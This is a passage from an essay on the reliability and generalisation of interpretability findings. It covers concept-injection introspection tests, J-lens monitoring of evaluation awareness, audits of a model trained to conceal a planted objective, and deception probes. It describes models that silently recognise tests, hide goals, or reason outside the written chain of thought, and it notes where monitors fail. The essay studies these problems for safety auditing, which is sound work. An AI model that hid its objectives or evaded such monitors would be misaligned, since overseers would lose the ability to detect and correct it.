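Researchers can partly get around premise 4 by putting a known state into a model and asking about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations in an unrelated conversation. He told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

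Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. It almost never claimed to detect a concept when none had been injected. In the successful cases, it reported an injection before it had written the word for the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

This shows that a model's report can sometimes depend on its internal state. Lindsey knew for certain only that he had added a vector. Whether the model was then thinking about bread is the kind of question premise 4 raises. The Intrinsic Perspective argues that "introspection" may be the wrong word once researchers run proper controls.

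Gurnee and colleagues also tried writing the start of the model's reply themselves, so that it already claimed to have detected something. With nothing injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the J-lens had shown earlier, while the model was reading the question. When the researchers injected "lightning" at that earlier point, the model named lightning, and across the concepts they tested, it named the injected one in most trials. This rate isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the model no longer had to decide whether it had noticed anything. The "elephant" result also shows that a model can draw on something inside it when it names a "thought" that nobody injected.

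### Agreement between methods

Defenders of interpretability can also point out that many sciences study things nobody can observe directly. Most physicists came to accept atoms in the early twentieth century, after Jean Perrin showed that very different ways of estimating the number of atoms in a given amount of a substance gave similar results. If the results of several methods indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, the lack of a direct measurement may matter less.

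Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they would not make the same mistakes. Suppose each method wrongly detects a suspicion of being tested in 10% of the cases where the model has none. Both will be wrong in 1% of those cases if their errors are independent, but in as many as 10% if they share a flaw. According to Nanda, the J-lens and natural language autoencoders probably share some errors because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. He still thinks their agreement on evaluation awareness gives some support to each.

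The rigged calculator is a better case because two quite different methods, an attribution graph and text readouts, both indicated that Opus 4.6 had relied on its own answer. This finding is about a causal process, and it is easier to get different methods to agree about that than about beliefs. The four premises rule out transparent access, but they still allow a well-supported claim about a particular step in a computation.

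### How much to rely on it

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he hoped for something like a brain scan that could find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and thought this was urgent because models might become extremely powerful before anyone understood them.

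Nanda replied to this kind of hope the following month, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that neither interpretability nor any other current approach would give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. Interpretability methods have errors, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Amodei and Nanda both wanted more interpretability research, but they disagreed about whether to plan on its becoming reliable.

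In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a task with a checkable result, and trying the simplest method first, even if that means just asking the model. For this purpose, it matters little whether a readout shows what the model is thinking, as long as auditors do better with it than without it. The weakness is that checkable tasks mostly involve behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

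Potts is enthusiastic about interpretability, but in August 2025 he conceded that it had not yet come close to making AI safer. He gave the example of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without analysing circuits or activations. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

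Work on the J-space has changed these positions only a little. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts because it takes little compute, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. A bad habit that training has made automatic might bypass it, as line-breaking does. Nanda thinks the J-lens is worth building for Google's Gemini models, though he expects many false positives and thinks it will be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. He also wants a backup for the chain of thought, since larger models may be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If the J-lens suggested that a model had silently recognised a test, he would raise his estimate of the likelihood "by a moderate amount".

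## What carries over between models and domains, and how to word a claim

An auditor who wants to rely on a published finding is usually examining a different model from the one in the paper, or the same model in a different kind of use. The seven cases give some idea of what tends to carry over.

### The seven cases side by side

| Behaviour | Model | Method | Domain | Varied later | What held | What failed |
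|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | GPT-2 small | Patching and ablating heads | 15 sentence templates | Ablation, metric, prompts | Repeating both names causes errors | The 87% score |
| Adding modulo $p$ | Small transformers | Working out the algorithm | Every possible sum | Seed, attention design, other groups | Neurons that follow waves | One algorithm for all networks |
| Responding to a concept | BERT, GPT-2, Pythia and others | Labelling neurons and SAE features | Ordinary text | Dataset, dictionary size, seed | A core of stable features | Many individual labels |
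| Ending a rhyming line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs, then interventions | One couplet, then 25 poems | Poem, model, method | Steering at the newline in Opus 4.6 and Gemma2 9B | The same steering in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Lying | Llama 3.3 70B | Linear probe | Short factual sentences | Kind of lie, layer, model | Detecting plain falsehoods told on instruction | Detecting concealed beliefs |
| Recognising a test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Text readouts | 16 tests and real conversations | Prompt wording, steering | Mentions of a test mostly changed as expected | Showing suspicion that the model had written down |
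| Pursuing a hidden objective | A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Audits with SAEs and text readouts | One planted objective | Tools, access to data, concealment training | Readouts helped without the data | White-box tools against stricter concealment training |

Some of these findings did not hold when only the method changed. The score of the GPT-2 small circuit changed with the choice of ablation, and two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds learned different features. Part of what researchers had reported was therefore a property of their method. The lie probes and neuron labels mostly failed when the inputs changed, and the claims about rhyme and modular addition failed when the network changed. Each problem needs its own check, because training more SAEs on newspapers won't show what a neuron does on court judgments.

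However, few of the follow-up studies changed only one thing. Most of the work on rhyme in open models, for example, used both a new model and a new method. The readouts of Opus 4.6 may look robust in the table partly because nobody has repeated the awareness measurements on another model.

The claims that held tend to be less detailed than the ones that failed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with the same pattern, in which an algorithm stayed fairly stable across training, tasks and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. This is encouraging, but less detailed claims hold up more easily because fewer results could contradict them. The prediction about repeated names is a better kind of success because it was specific and could easily have been wrong.

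### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a network link adjectives to their nouns. If she retrains the network from another seed, she has no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Something other than the head numbers would have to match before she could say that both networks have the same mechanism.

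The cognitive scientist Sean Trott addresses this problem in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Neuroscientists face it too, since no two brains are alike, and they compare cells by their genes, connections and firing patterns. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence for language models. The table lists them with what he reports about induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

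| Correspondence | What matches in the two models | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the parts do | Found in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | When in training they appear | Similar course across models |
| Positional | Which layer they are in, or how deep as a share of all layers | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | Paired with a head that attends to the previous token |
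| Configurational | Where they lie among the possible weights or activations | Untested, as far as Trott knows |

Only the functional match is strictly necessary, in his view. The others add confidence and help to describe how two models differ.

Induction heads are the best candidate for a finding that holds for language models in general. Trott suggests that they recur because their function concerns tokens, which are what a model processes, and because it directly helps predict the next token. If he is right, deception is a less promising candidate, because it is a human concept with no such simple link to the training task.

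The evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the table. The relational match follows from how researchers define an induction circuit, which is as a pair of such heads. Researchers also disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. And finding induction heads in every model doesn't mean that one list of components will be correct for all of them. When Bayat Makou's group ran a circuit-finding algorithm on a task of this kind, even repeated runs on the same model gave different circuits.

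Trott ran his own test on a simpler part, the head that attends to the previous token. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds of each. At 16 points in training he gave them sentences from ten English stories and scored every head by

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to the token before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always looks exactly one token back scores 1.

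In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to specialise at nearly the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Training trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, specialisation started slightly earlier, and scores rose faster and reached higher values.

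The heads' positions matched much less closely. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two scores that start low, climb at around the same stage and then level off will correlate strongly. Larger models could also have higher peaks partly because they have more heads, which gives the best one more chances to score well. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so he hasn't yet shown the functional match he considers essential. He also deliberately chose an easy case, a single family of models trained on the same data. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* calls the agreement between seeds a reassuring proof of concept, which seems about right.

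Using software to repeat the analysis on each new model may well be enough for a company that audits one model. But the company would still need some account of what should match to decide whether the new result agrees with the old one.

### An explanation that fails after a shift

A change of domain can be a problem even when the model stays the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a theorem about this for explanations of tabular data, such as customer records. The argument also applies to neural networks.

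Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs used to test an explanation. The theorem compares the loss (the average error) of predictions based on the explanation with the loss of the true model. It makes two assumptions:

- On $P$, the two losses differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon_0$.
- There is a region $A$ of inputs on which the explanation's loss is higher than the true model's by at least $\delta$ on average.

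Now mix in more inputs from $A$, so that a share $\lambda$ of the new collection comes from that region and the rest from $P$. The explanation's excess loss on the mixture is a weighted average of its excess on the two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; \lambda\delta - (1-\lambda)\varepsilon_0 \;\ge\; \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

To make the excess at least $\Delta$, it is enough to choose

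$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta + \varepsilon_0}{\delta}$$

as long as this is no more than 1.

Take the made-up neuron that responds to both football scores and legal citations. A researcher who has read only newspapers labels it "football scores" and uses the label to predict when it is active. Suppose she is wrong on 1% of newspaper passages, but on 80% of passages with legal citations. The network is never wrong about itself, so $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.8$. An excess error of 15 points needs

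$$\lambda = \frac{0.15 + 0.01}{0.8} = 0.2$$

If a fifth of the passages now come from court judgments full of citations, the theorem implies that her label is wrong at least 15% of the time. The exact figure is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.8$, or about 17%. The bound is lower because it allows for an explanation that beats the true model elsewhere, which can't happen here.

The theorem assumes that the region $A$ exists, so it doesn't show that every explanation is wrong. It also doesn't show where $A$ is or how likely real use is to move towards it. The shift is modest only if the explanation is badly wrong in $A$. If the label failed on 20% of citations instead of 80%, $\lambda$ would have to be 0.8, which is a large shift. Li's summary also slightly overstates the result by describing the true model as unchanged by the shift. The theorem only limits the change in that model's loss to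 $\lambda$ times the largest possible loss.

Li recommends keeping a set of explanations that fit about equally well. For white-box findings, the inputs on which these explanations disagree are also good places to look for $A$. For example, the Clock and Pizza formulas agree on $4+4$ modulo 7 but differ greatly on $2+6$. A researcher who tested only sums of a number with itself could not have told them apart.

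### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

A finding that carries over to new inputs should help predict what a model will do with them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires them to nest properly. So "(())" was correct and "(()" was incorrect whichever rule a model had learned. All the models got at least 99% of such strings right.

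The counting and nesting rules give different answers for a string like "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. On strings like this, some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first bracket. The researchers asked whether they could predict which rule a model would follow without showing it any of these strings.

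The researchers looked for attention heads that distinguished the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models in which at least one head did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This held among the two-layer models and among the three-layer models, so depth alone doesn't explain it. The researchers found a similar association in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Models with a head that picked out the main verb's auxiliary, such as the "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", tended to move the right word to the front in new kinds of sentence.

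Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with a more common type followed it more often. The more common heads had made models worse at using the rule, even though their presence was a good sign that a model would use it. The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6%, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at just 0.24. Ablating heads only on familiar strings would therefore have revealed little about what they do on unfamiliar ones.

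This is the clearest positive result on unseen inputs among the studies here, and it came from association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. It fits poorly with Joshi and colleagues' view that causal evidence is the key to findings that generalise. But the association holds across a population of very similar networks, and it might disappear in networks trained differently. The approach also can't be repeated on Claude, because nobody can train 270 versions of it to find out which internal signs go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal features predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did. It seems safest to say that an auditor can use a correlate to forecast, provided she has checked how well it has predicted in models like the one she is auditing and doesn't call it the mechanism.

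### Proposals for stating a claim

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. The wording of 47–54% of the claims could imply more than the method had shown, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. Language models did most of the classifying, and seven of them given the same instructions produced figures ranging from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the papers' findings are unreliable.

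The vocabulary is unsettled even within their own material. The survey instructions classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the highest rung, but their checklist for authors classifies "X encodes Y" as an association, the lowest.

They propose that researchers state three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in how often a model refuses. The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about. The *equivalence class* contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Their checklist also includes what the researchers varied and where the claim stops applying.

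Authors can write down the estimand and the interventions in a few sentences. Gathering the evidence takes more work, since interventions require many experiments and often people to judge the outputs. Nobody can list the full equivalence class for a large model, because even the tiny XOR network had thousands of explanations. Authors could instead name the most plausible rival explanations that they haven't ruled out.

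Hu and colleagues are more concerned with the steps between an observation and a mechanism. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a model contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
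4. Show how the parts work together.
5. Find out what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit.

Zebra finches illustrate the third principle. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect didn't show what the region normally does. Ablating an attention head can mislead in much the same way.

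Following all five principles would take a series of experiments at several levels of detail, which is more than most papers could include. Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may follow only some of the principles. The list can still help authors choose the verb in a claim. A team that has only ablated a head can write that the head affects the answer, but not that it copies the name.

Words like "deception" and "awareness" bring in assumptions about a model's mind as well as its mechanism. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ask authors who use such words to declare one of three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something, in a stated setting and by a stated measure. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has consequences that matter for safety. Causal-mechanistic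 evidence shows why the behaviour happens, using interventions and tests of other explanations. A study can supply causal-mechanistic evidence without the other two kinds.

Gupta and colleagues applied their advice to the deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill's group had trained. They wrote prompts in which the model said false things without trying to mislead anyone, because it was being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant, or translating a liar's line. The probes often flagged these replies as deceptive. On this evidence, "detects deception" is too strong, and "detects some kinds of false or deceptive-sounding reply" would be more accurate.

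The higher levels of evidence that Gupta and colleagues describe take a lot of resources to reach. Showing that a behaviour misleads people usually requires human participants, and a causal claim needs controls for every plausible alternative explanation. Waiting for such evidence could also be dangerous, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence once helped to delay the regulation of tobacco. They reply that a company or government can act on weak evidence as long as nobody describes it as strong. For example, behavioural evidence may already justify monitoring a model. This seems right, and it gives people much less reason to overstate a finding to get someone to act on it.

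### Rewriting "Claude plans its rhymes"

The headline version of Anthropic's result is four words long, and each part of it claims more than the experiments support.

| Phrase | Bounded version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Claude" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The evidence for Opus 4.6 is one couplet, which it may have seen in training |
| "plans" | has features for candidate rhyme words at the newline, and these affect the line that follows | The experiments don't separate a plan from a stored guess about later words |
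| "plans", read as "always plans" | in about half of the poems examined | The team found no such features in the rest |
| "its" | words that Haiku chose, reported separately from words that researchers inserted | The 70% success rate is for inserted words |
| "rhymes" | the last word of a line in a short poem | Nobody used this method on longer forms or other tasks |

The combined claim would read, "In about half of the short rhyming poems examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for possible rhyme words at the newline before a line. In tests on a sample of poems, changing such features often changed how the line ended."

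A paper could then add the details that Joshi and colleagues ask for. For the carrot couplet, one estimand is the change in the share of rewritten lines that end in "green". With "green" added at the newline and "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed, the share was 73%. Without these changes, about 90% of the lines ended in "habit", "it" or "rabbit", so at most about 10% ended in "green", and the effect was at least about 63 percentage points. The paper would also name the stored guess about later words as the main rival explanation.

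The longer version takes some effort to read and wouldn't work as a headline. "Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme before it writes the line" is a reasonable short form because it names the model, and "can" doesn't imply that the model always does this.

To widen the claim from Haiku to other Claude models, researchers could write a few hundred new opening lines and keep them unpublished. They would use half of the lines to choose a layer and a steering strength for each model, then test those fixed settings on the other half. Inserting unrelated features at the same strength would show how often the ending changes anyway. If the rhyme features did clearly better than the unrelated ones in every model, the researchers could replace "Claude 3.5 Haiku" in the claim with the list of models tested. They would have to name as an exception any model that behaved like Llama 3.1 8B.
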